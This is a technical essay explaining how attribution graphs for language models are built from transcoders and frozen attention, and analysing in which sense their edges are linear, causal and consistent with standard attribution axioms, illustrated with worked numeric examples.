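# Attribution Graphs as Local Linear Explanations, and Whether They Are Causal

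## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the internal features that were active while the model processed them, and the candidate next words. Each edge is labeled with a number that measures one node's direct contribution to another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a neural network's internal computation in terms a person can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* and applied them to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The core calculation, which traces linear contributions between sparse features on a single prompt, had appeared earlier in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski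 and Nanda, 2024) and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers have since extended the graphs to a model that takes images as well as words (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and to a diffusion model (*DifFRACT*, 2026).

Whether we can read an attribution graph as a record of causes depends on how it is built. The construction starts from the parts of the model itself.

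### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. The model then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and attribution relies on splitting it back into these parts. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to produce scores called logits. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

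Each layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the neurons.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head has two separable parts, called the QK and OV circuits. The QK circuit computes a score for each position up to the current one and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The OV circuit applies a fixed linear map to the residual stream at each position and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. This second step is linear once the attention pattern is given, but the pattern itself is not linear, because raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others.

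The remaining part, normalization, is also nonlinear, because the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its overall size, which depends on every entry. This happens before a sublayer takes its input.

### From neurons to features

Neurons are hard to interpret as graph nodes because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a network stores three concepts there, 120 degrees apart, a readout along one direction gives −0.5 when only another concept is active, at strength 1. A threshold at zero removes this interference as long as the concepts rarely occur together, so a network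 can benefit from storing many rare concepts in few dimensions.

To undo the crowding, researchers train a second, much wider network in which only a few units are active on any input. A feature is one of these units, and it often matches a concept that a person can name. The best-known version, the sparse autoencoder, takes a vector from inside the model and reconstructs the same vector from a handful of features. It therefore models a representation: it gives a list of what is present at one place. A transcoder has nearly the same architecture but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the output of that MLP, so it models a computation. In symbols, with x the MLP's input and y its predicted output,

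z = ReLU(W x + b),  y = V z + c.

The vector z holds the feature activations, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of W), which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector (its column of V), which the feature adds to the output. Training rewards close predictions and penalizes feature activity, which keeps most entries of z at zero.

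The difference between transcoders and sparse autoencoders matters when tracing how an earlier feature affects a later one. Sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP are connected through many nonlinear neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters for a later feature on one prompt. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature would have any effect on another prompt. Between two transcoder features at the same position, the direct contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation varies with the prompt, because the dot product is computed from the trained weights. Transcoder features also seem about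 as interpretable as autoencoder features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the output of the MLP it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When many consecutive layers amplify the same concept, a CLT can represent it as one feature, which shortens the graph. On one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

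It has become less clear how far neurons need replacing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. These copies are a small part of most dictionaries but roughly half of the features active in late layers. Neurons at their highest activations were also about as interpretable as transcoder features. Features were still better at capturing narrow concepts. The best-matching feature fired on the phrase for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, compared with almost none for neurons. So features are more useful than neurons mainly in early layers and for rare, specific concepts, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of their method could run on raw neurons.

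### Building the local replacement model

An attribution graph does not describe the original model directly. It describes a substitute, fitted to one prompt in three steps.

1. *Replace the MLPs.* Transcoder features take the place of the neurons in every layer. The result is the replacement model, and one can run it on any text. It is a rough stand-in. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its top next-token prediction agreed with the original's on 50% of test prompts, which Ameisen and colleagues had restricted to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small reconstruction errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

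2. *Freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators.* The original model runs once on the prompt, and the researchers record where each head looked and what each normalization step divided by. They then treat these values as constants. Attention heads still carry information from one position to another, but now as a fixed linear map. The price is that the graph shows what a head copied and not why it looked there, a gap that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later set out to fill.

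3. *Add error nodes.* At each layer and token position the transcoder's output misses the MLP's true output by some amount. With invented numbers, if the MLP produced (2.0, −1.0) and the transcoder (1.7, −0.8), the error node supplies the constant (0.3, −0.2). An error node has outgoing edges and no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains where its value came from.

This is the local replacement model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the gate on each feature, a threshold that the feature's total input must pass before the feature turns on. On the prompt it was built for, it reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly or, according to *DifFRACT*, up to floating-point error.

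The error nodes force this exact match, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a transcoder that output zero for every input would match exactly, because the error nodes would carry the whole MLP output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who use the same construction on open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that the two models behave identically only on the given input. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Two models can therefore agree on every number for one prompt but compute those numbers by different mechanisms, and the difference would show only if someone changed something.

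### The acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues explain their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation. The 18-layer model completed it with "DAG", a single token in its tokenizer. The graph has four kinds of node: embeddings of the prompt's tokens, active features, error nodes, and output logits, here the logit for "DAG". Each edge runs from an earlier node to a later one, and its value is the source's activation times the weight between the two.

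Three main paths lead to the answer, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features active on "Digital" have positive edges to features that promote D as the first remaining letter, features on "Analytics" to those that promote A as the second, and features on "Group" to those that promote G as the last. These letter features connect positively to features for saying "DAG" and to the logit, partly through a group of features that promotes the opening "DA". Other features that respond to being inside an acronym, or just after an N that begins one, also raise the logit.

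Each word group also has a direct edge to the logit. An edge is direct if no other feature lies between its two ends, though the contribution may still travel through the residual stream and several attention heads. A contribution that passes through another feature is a path of two or more edges. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing what attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because its attention patterns are frozen.

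The final diagram is heavily edited. A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm first removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then merge similar features into groups called supernodes. For instance, three different features respond to the word "digital", but they can be merged because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt. People also name the features, based on the texts that activate each one most and the tokens it promotes. These names can be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

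### Interventions, and three ways to read an edge

To check a graph, researchers change activations inside the original model and observe the effects. *Ablation* sets a component's activation to zero or to a reference value such as an average. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, researchers might replace the activations at "Digital" with those from a prompt that says "Basic" instead. *Steering* sets an activation to a value the researcher chooses, often well outside its normal range. (Ameisen and colleagues also call some of their steering experiments patching, although they involve no second prompt.) To change a per-layer transcoder feature's activation from 4 to 0, researchers subtract 4 times the feature's decoder vector from the MLP's output.

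Hanna and Ameisen tested prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an" because "accountant" follows. Ablating the features for the upcoming word, by setting them to zero, made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Steering, by multiplying those features by five, made the correct "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each supernode by −1 while keeping attention patterns fixed. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the matching letter features, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group, consistent with the graph. The group for A in second place, which held a single feature, had only a minor effect on the logit until they changed the factor to −5.

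These experiments reveal an ambiguity in the edges. In an example with invented numbers, the "D first" features are treated as one node and the "DA" feature as another. The "D first" node has activation 4 and the weight between the two nodes is 0.5, so the edge is 2.0. The "A second" feature contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 0.2, so the total input to "DA" is 3.0.

A reader can interpret the 2.0 as a *share of a sum*, meaning that two thirds of the "DA" feature's input came from this source. The 2.0 can also be read through a *derivative*. The target's input rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of source activation, so increasing the source's activation by 0.1 would raise that input by 0.05. The edge is this rate multiplied by the source's activation of 4. Both readings are true by construction inside the local replacement model, where the frozen quantities cannot change.

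The edge can also be read as a *prediction about an intervention*, namely that setting the source to zero in the original model will reduce the target's input from 3.0 to 1.0. People usually want this kind of prediction from a causal explanation, but the graph's arithmetic does not guarantee that it is correct. In the original model, the intervention can change attention patterns and normalization denominators, and the MLPs may respond differently from the features that replace them, so the actual drop may be more or less than 2.0.

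## In what sense is the graph linear, and what does it linearize?

An attribution graph is linear in a narrow sense. Once the attention patterns and normalization denominators of one prompt are fixed, a feature's preactivation, which is its total input before its gate, is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features. Ameisen and colleagues note that this does not hold for the activation that comes out of the gate. The model's output is not a linear function of the prompt.

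### The four factors of an edge

Take a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer. The edge between them is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),  where w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_(s,ℓ) · J_ℓ · e_t.

The number a_s is the source's activation on the prompt. The vectors d_(s,ℓ) are its decoder vectors, one for each layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from layer ℓ at the source's token position to the layer and position of the target, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. Only a_s is a property of the source's activity, and the other three factors make up the weight.

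J is a Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, computed with stop-gradients, which treat MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. Only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain, so J is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. The frozen denominators also scale the vector by constant factors, which Dunefsky and colleagues estimate on each prompt by comparing the vector's length before and after normalization.

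Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the normalization denominators are 1. The source has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0), and the target, one layer later at the same position, has encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The residual path contributes (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6. One attention head attends to its own position with weight 0.25, and its OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, so this path contributes 0.25 × (0, 1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.2. The two contributions add up to a weight of 0.8, and multiplying by the source's activation gives an edge of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the source were at an earlier token, the residual path would contribute nothing.

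Researchers compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the original model that starts from the target's encoder vector and keeps the stop-gradients in place. For each source, they take the dot product of the resulting gradient with the source's decoder vectors and multiply by the source's activation. This avoids summing the paths one at a time, which would be impractical because ten layers with ten heads each already allow about 26 billion paths that never leave a single position. Each target needs its own pass, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of active features.

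The derivation also works for targets that aren't features. For a logit, the token's output vector replaces e_t. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) instead uses the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. The resulting graphs explain why the concept is detectable, not why the model chose a token. Ablating features that appeared only in the logit graph changed the generated token in 92% to 100% of cases but hardly moved the probe score. The graph is therefore linear relative to a chosen readout, and two readouts of the same run can give graphs with different important features.

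### Why the edges add up

Because the residual stream is a sum, the target's input splits into the vectors that embeddings, features and error nodes wrote, carried forward by the frozen attention heads. The dot product of a sum with e_t is the sum of the dot products, so

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t),

where h_t is the target's preactivation. The error nodes make this exact for the original run.

Ameisen and colleagues describe this correctly in words, as the sum of a node's incoming edges, but their formula sums the weights w and leaves out the activations. The two versions agree for embeddings and error nodes, which have no separate activation, but differ for features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, also omits the activation, giving the edge as decoder times Jacobian times encoder. That formula is right only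 if the decoder vector has already been scaled by the activation.

The sum must also account for biases, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input. Ameisen and colleagues write the encoder without a bias, while Draye and colleagues include one in both the encoder and the decoder. An encoder bias enters the target's preactivation without coming from any earlier node, so the exact sum is h_t = b_t + Σ_s A(s→t). A decoder bias is a constant vector added to the MLP output, and it can have its own node or be counted in the error node. Dunefsky and colleagues give learned bias vectors their own nodes, as endpoints of the graph alongside the token embeddings. Either convention keeps the sum exact, but leaving the biases out makes it wrong by a fixed amount.

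### The gate

The sum accounts for the preactivation, but later parts of the model receive the gate's output. Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU gate, which outputs the preactivation unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise.

Suppose the source from the earlier example, with activation 2 and weight 0.8, is one of two features that feed a target. The other has activation 3 and weight −0.2. Everything else, including embeddings, error nodes and any bias, contributes 0.5, and the threshold is 1. These numbers are invented too. The preactivation is

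2 × 0.8 + 3 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5,

so the target is on, with activation 1.5. (Summing the weights without the activations would give 1.1.)

Halving the first source reduces its edge from 1.6 to 0.8, so the graph predicts that the target's activation will fall by 0.8. The preactivation does fall by 0.8, to 0.7, but this is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activation falls by the full 1.5. If the target has a weight of 0.5 to a logit, the logit falls by 0.75 through this path instead of the predicted 0.4.

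The edge from the first source does predict the target's activation exactly when that source is reduced by up to about 31%, because the target stays on as long as the source is above 1.375. Removing the second source, which inhibits the target, raises the activation from 1.5 to 2.1, exactly as its edge predicts. So the local replacement model is piecewise linear. Its linear description is exact over a region of possible activations and fails at the boundary where some gate switches.

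Inactive features are also part of that boundary. A feature with preactivation 0.9 and threshold 1 has no node in the graph, but an extra input of 0.2 would turn it on at 1.1. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include features that are inactive on that prompt. They found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Graphs leave out inactive features by default, and adding them requires guessing which of the millions to look at.

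Some descriptions of the method also freeze the gates. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* lists ReLUs among the frozen nonlinearities and calls the result locally linear around the input. If the gate in the example were held open, halving the source would lower the target by exactly 0.8. The prediction is then correct by definition, but only for a simpler model in which a feature can never turn off.

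### Why the graph is not a Taylor expansion

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the change in input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to such an approximation. The comparison is right about the value but not about the slope, because the local replacement model's derivatives leave out every effect that runs through attention patterns or normalization denominators. The derivatives also come from transcoder features instead of MLPs, and the slopes of the two can differ even at a point where their outputs match.

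Normalization gives the simplest example. Let f(x) = w·x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x, and take w = (2, 1) and x = (3, 4). Then |x| = 5, w·x = 10 and f = 2. The ordinary gradient takes account of the fact that changing x also changes its length:

∇f = w/|x| − (w·x) x/|x|³ = (0.4, 0.2) − (0.24, 0.32) = (0.16, −0.12).

Multiplying each entry by its input gives 0.48 and −0.48, which sum to zero. By Euler's theorem, if scaling the input by a factor c scales a function by c^k, then the gradient times the input sums to k times the function's value. Doubling x leaves f unchanged, so k is 0 and the contributions cancel for any x.

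A stop-gradient freezes the denominator at 5, so the function becomes w·x/5, which is linear. Its gradient is (0.4, 0.2) and the contributions are 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to the function's full value of 2. Without the stop-gradient, the contributions would not sum to this value, and the attribution would be useless.

But the frozen gradient mispredicts the effect of small changes. Raising the second coordinate from 4 to 5 lowers f to about 1.89. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.12, close to the true 0.11, while the frozen one predicts a rise of 0.2. Neither correctly predicts the effect of a full ablation. Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves f at exactly 2, because the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion, although the frozen attribution credited this coordinate with 0.8 of that 2.

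Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general version of this result. When gradient times input passes back through a normalization layer, the total is multiplied by ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about 1/100,000 of the total remains. They also showed that the total changes in attention heads whenever the attention scores covary with the token vectors, which they probably do, since the scores are computed from those vectors. To correct this, they treated attention weights and normalization denominators as constants, as attribution graphs do. The resulting explanations outperformed existing methods on most of the text, image and molecule classification tasks. However, those tests added or removed parts of the input and didn't check predictions about internal features.

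The error from freezing the denominator depends on the vector added to the residual stream. To first order, adding a vector changes the stream's length only if the vector has a component along the stream. If the stream has length 100, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to it raises the length only to about 100.12, so the denominator barely changes. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes freezing more reasonable in a real model than my two-dimensional example suggests.

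For large interventions, however, the local replacement model predicts the wrong size for many perturbation effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing denominators are the cause.

A model may also use the denominator as part of its computation. The norm of the residual stream often grows exponentially across layers, and Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that this lets later layers reduce the influence of old information by writing new information at a larger scale. A feature that wrote at a larger scale in this way would shrink the share of everything already in the stream, but the graph would have no edge for that effect.

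Frozen attention leaves a similar gap, as Hanna and Ameisen note. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". On such a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model attended to that word.

### Other methods that freeze the same parts

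Attribution graphs belong to a family of methods that multiply an activation by some kind of derivative. The simplest, gradient times activation, uses the ordinary derivative of the output. A closely related method, attribution patching, multiplies that derivative by the difference between the activation's values in two runs. If the activation is zero in the second run, the two methods give results of equal size and opposite sign.

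Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and redistributes it backward, one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. According to *RelP* (2025), each component's share depends on the local Jacobian, the activations and the relevance of the layer above. This procedure often reduces to a gradient with some parts held constant. For normalization layers, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the propagation rule is gradient times input with the standard deviation held constant.

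*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the idea to a whole language model at once. Its "detached Jacobian" freezes the normalization denominators, the attention patterns and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function. This leaves one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about one in a million at 32-bit precision for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The ordinary Jacobian didn't reproduce the output. The method relies on layers without biases, because multiplying the input by a matrix can't add a constant.

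| Method | Constants | MLPs | Contributions sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | None | Ordinary derivative | Often not the output |
| Relevance propagation (Ali and colleagues) | Attention weights, denominators | Ordinary derivative | The output, apart from biases and smooth activation functions |
| Detached Jacobian (Golden) | Attention weights, denominators, activation gates | Frozen gate times a linear part | The final vector |
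| Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | Attention weights, denominators, errors | Transcoder features with live gates | Each feature's preactivation |

Golden states that the linear reconstruction holds only at the exact input. A short distance away, the detached Jacobian is very different. The name "locally linear" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the same linear map also works for nearby inputs. A few pilot examples suggest that the matrices carry some information beyond their own prompt. Golden took a middle-layer matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a run on "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This demonstrates steering, but it doesn't test whether the matrix describes how the model computed its original answer.

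An exact reconstruction is also weak evidence because many different linear maps can achieve it. Consider the product Swish(u) · v, which many current MLPs use, where Swish(u) is u times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on u. With u = 2 and v = 3, the product is about 5.28. Golden freezes Swish(u), which credits the whole 5.28 to v. One could instead freeze v and the factor inside Swish, which would credit the whole 5.28 to u. Both decompositions are linear and exact, but they attribute the entire output to different inputs.

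Freezing attention patterns involves the same kind of choice. It gives all the credit to the information that a head copied, and Ali and colleagues note that the query side, which helps determine where the head attends, implicitly receives zero. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit through the attention scores as well, and some versions of its method split credit equally among queries, keys and the copied values, which is also a convention. An attribution graph's zeros for attention effects therefore result from what its builders froze, and don't show that those effects are absent.

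### The influence score

An edge covers only direct contributions, but researchers also need to know how much a node matters through all the paths from it to the output. Ameisen and colleagues compute this as follows.

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value. (Setting negative edges to zero is an alternative.)
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N.
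3. Add up paths of every length: B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

The entry of N² for two nodes is the sum of the strengths of all two-step paths between them, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. N³ gives the same sum for three-step paths. The series is finite because edges only run forward. A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in B for the logits, weighted by the logits' probabilities.

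In the gate example, the target's incoming edges were 1.6 and −0.6 from the two sources, and 0.5, which we can treat as coming from a single embedding. The absolute values sum to 2.7, so the shares are 0.59, 0.22 and 0.19. If the logit gets 0.75 of its normalized input from the target and 0.25 directly from the first source, the first source's influence on the logit is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59 ≈ 0.69. The second source's influence is 0.17 and the embedding's is 0.14.

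The second source gets 17% of the influence even though it lowered the target. The score ignores sign, so a feature that works against the answer can score the same as one that supports it. It also hides cancellation. If a source raises a logit by 2 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another, its net contribution is zero, but both paths add to its influence. Setting negative edges to zero avoids counting suppression as support, but it also removes suppressors from the ranking.

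Chen and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier unsigned method, and their signed scores show what that method can miss. They studied prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the second "Bob" triggers attention heads that suppress "Bob" as an answer. The signed scores still gave strong credit to the first "Bob" but showed suppression at the second. This pattern was absent from control prompts with three different names. An unsigned score would record both mentions as influential.

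Normalization also discards scale. Dividing all three edges into the target by 100 would leave their shares unchanged, so an influence of 0.17 is not 0.17 of a logit and can't be read as the expected effect of an ablation. The score also doesn't reflect how close a feature is to its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues have to use the absolute size of each ablation effect when they compare it with the influence between features, so the comparison can't test whether the graph's directions are right.

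The score is mainly used for pruning, where these losses matter less. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236. The remaining edges keep their original signs and sizes, so a reader who wants to know whether a feature helped or hindered the answer has to check those edges.

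## Which attribution axioms does the graph satisfy?

An attribution axiom is a condition that any method of dividing credit for an output should meet. The best-known list comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They turned to axioms because they could not determine by experiment which attribution method was right. If perturbing the supposedly important pixels of an image gives a strange result, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the fact that the perturbed image is unlike anything in the training data.

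The weights of single edges in an attribution graph satisfy almost all the axioms, signed sums over paths satisfy most of them, and influence scores satisfy almost none.

### The axioms

Let F be the function a network computes, x an input with n entries, and x′ a baseline input that represents the absence of whatever x contains. An attribution method gives each entry i a number A_i(F).

- *Completeness:* the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).
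- *Sensitivity (a):* if x and x′ differ only in entry i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(F) is not zero.
- *Sensitivity (b):* if F does not depend on entry i, then A_i(F) = 0.
- *Implementation invariance:* if F and G give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions.
- *Linearity:* A_i(αF + βG) = αA_i(F) + βA_i(G).
- *Symmetry:* if swapping entries i and j never changes F, and the two entries have equal values in x and equal values in x′, then A_i(F) = A_j(F).

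Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because if only one entry differs, it must receive the whole difference. Completeness also gives attributions a unit, so an attribution of 0.3 means 0.3 of the change in output. For this reason, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats this axiom as the basis for reading the size and sign of an attribution. In the economics of cost sharing, where much of this theory began, the same condition is called efficiency, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes.

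Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that satisfies the whole list, called integrated gradients:

A_i(F) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the change in each input entry. It is provably the only method that preserves symmetry among those that integrate gradients along a single path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness proofs of this kind fix the class of permitted methods in advance, which makes the result less decisive than it sounds.

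The usual benchmark for sharing credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let v(S) be the output when the entries in a set S have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. This is the average change in output when entry i switches on, taken over every order in which the entries could switch.

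Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value and integrated gradients on F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second entry is switched, whichever entry that is, so the Shapley value gives each entry 1/2. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller entry, so integrated gradients gives it the full 1. Both methods satisfy every axiom on the list, so the axioms don't determine how to split credit for a joint effect, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. The Shapley value also takes far more computation, since 50 entries have about 10¹⁵ subsets, while integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

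### The baseline is zero activation

Each edge's value a_s · w equals (a_s − 0) · w, so the implicit baseline for the source's activation is zero.

Zero is a natural baseline for a feature, because most features are inactive on most tokens. It is less natural for the other sources. An all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any token, although Sundararajan and colleagues found that it worked well as a baseline for text models. A zero error node would mean the transcoder had reconstructed the MLP's output perfectly. The model never reaches the graph's baseline, because no text sets all of these sources to zero at once.

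The choice of baseline affects which features look important. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on the prompt and 3.5 on a similar prompt that leads to a different answer, and its weight to a target is 0.5. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) Its edge is 2.0 against a baseline of zero but only 0.25 against the other prompt, so it contributes a lot to the target but hardly explains why the two prompts differ. A second feature with the same weight has activation 0 on the prompt and 3 on the other one, which gives it no edge against zero and an edge of −1.5 against the other prompt. A zero baseline is therefore suited to showing what makes up the sum at the target, while a contrasting prompt is suited to explaining why the model gave one answer rather than the other. Edges computed against a contrasting prompt are only approximate, because the weights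 depend on attention patterns, which differ between the two prompts.

A baseline is not necessarily neutral when the model's output there is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can make the model's score for "elephant" zero. Attributions that use the altered picture as a baseline would reflect that change as well as the input.

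### Three levels of the graph

The function being attributed, F, differs by level. For an edge, F is the target's preactivation and the entries are the activations of its direct sources. For a path sum or an influence score, F is a logit and the entries are the nodes where paths begin, which are embeddings, error nodes and biases.

| Axiom | Edges | Signed path sums | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
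| Completeness | Yes | Yes, if each active feature outputs its preactivation | No |
| Sensitivity (a) | Yes | Not if a source only keeps a feature off | Not if a source only keeps a feature off |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Only within the local replacement model | Only within the local replacement model | No |

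A preactivation is a weighted sum of source activations plus a bias. Raising a source with weight w from zero to its activation a_s therefore changes the sum by a_s · w, regardless of the other sources' activations. The edge value equals both the source's integrated gradient and its Shapley value.

At the zero baseline only the bias remains, so completeness requires the edges to sum to h_t − b_t, which they do.

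The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) can trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. Because attribution is linear, a feature with an edge of 2.0 to one logit and 0.5 to the other has an edge of 1.5 to the difference.

*Signed path sums.* To get a node's total contribution, including what it does through other features, one has to add up the paths. A path contributes the activation of its first node multiplied by all the weights along the way. (Multiplying the edges would be wrong, since each edge already includes the activation of its own source.)

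Suppose all thresholds are zero. An embedding contributes 3.0 to a feature f and an error node contributes −0.5, so f has activation 2.5. Feature f connects to the logit with weight 2 and to a second feature g with weight 0.8, so g has activation 2.0. Feature g connects to the logit with weight −1.5. The logit is 2.5 × 2 − 2.0 × 1.5 = 2.0.

Increasing f by one unit raises the logit by 2 directly and changes it by 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2 through g, for a net increase of 0.8. The embedding's path sum is 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the error node's is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. Together they equal the full logit of 2.0.

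The general proof works the same way. We write the logit as a weighted sum of feature activations, replace each activation with the sum of that feature's inputs, and repeat until only embeddings, error nodes and biases are left. The procedure ends because edges only run forward. Each replacement requires the feature's activation to equal its preactivation, which is true of a JumpReLU gate when it is open. It is also true of the features kept by a TopK gate, which keeps the k largest preactivations and sets the rest to zero. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives its attribution formula on the condition that the target feature is among those kept. If a gate subtracted its threshold from the output, the activation and preactivation would differ by the threshold, which could be counted as a negative bias.

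Biases have to count as sources for the same reason. If an embedding contributes 3.0 to a feature with a bias of −0.5, the feature's activation is 2.5. A weight of 2 then gives a logit of 5. Removing the embedding turns the feature off and lowers the logit by 5, to 0, but the embedding's path sum is 6. The path sums add up to the logit only if the bias is also counted, with a path sum of −1.

### A source that keeps another feature off

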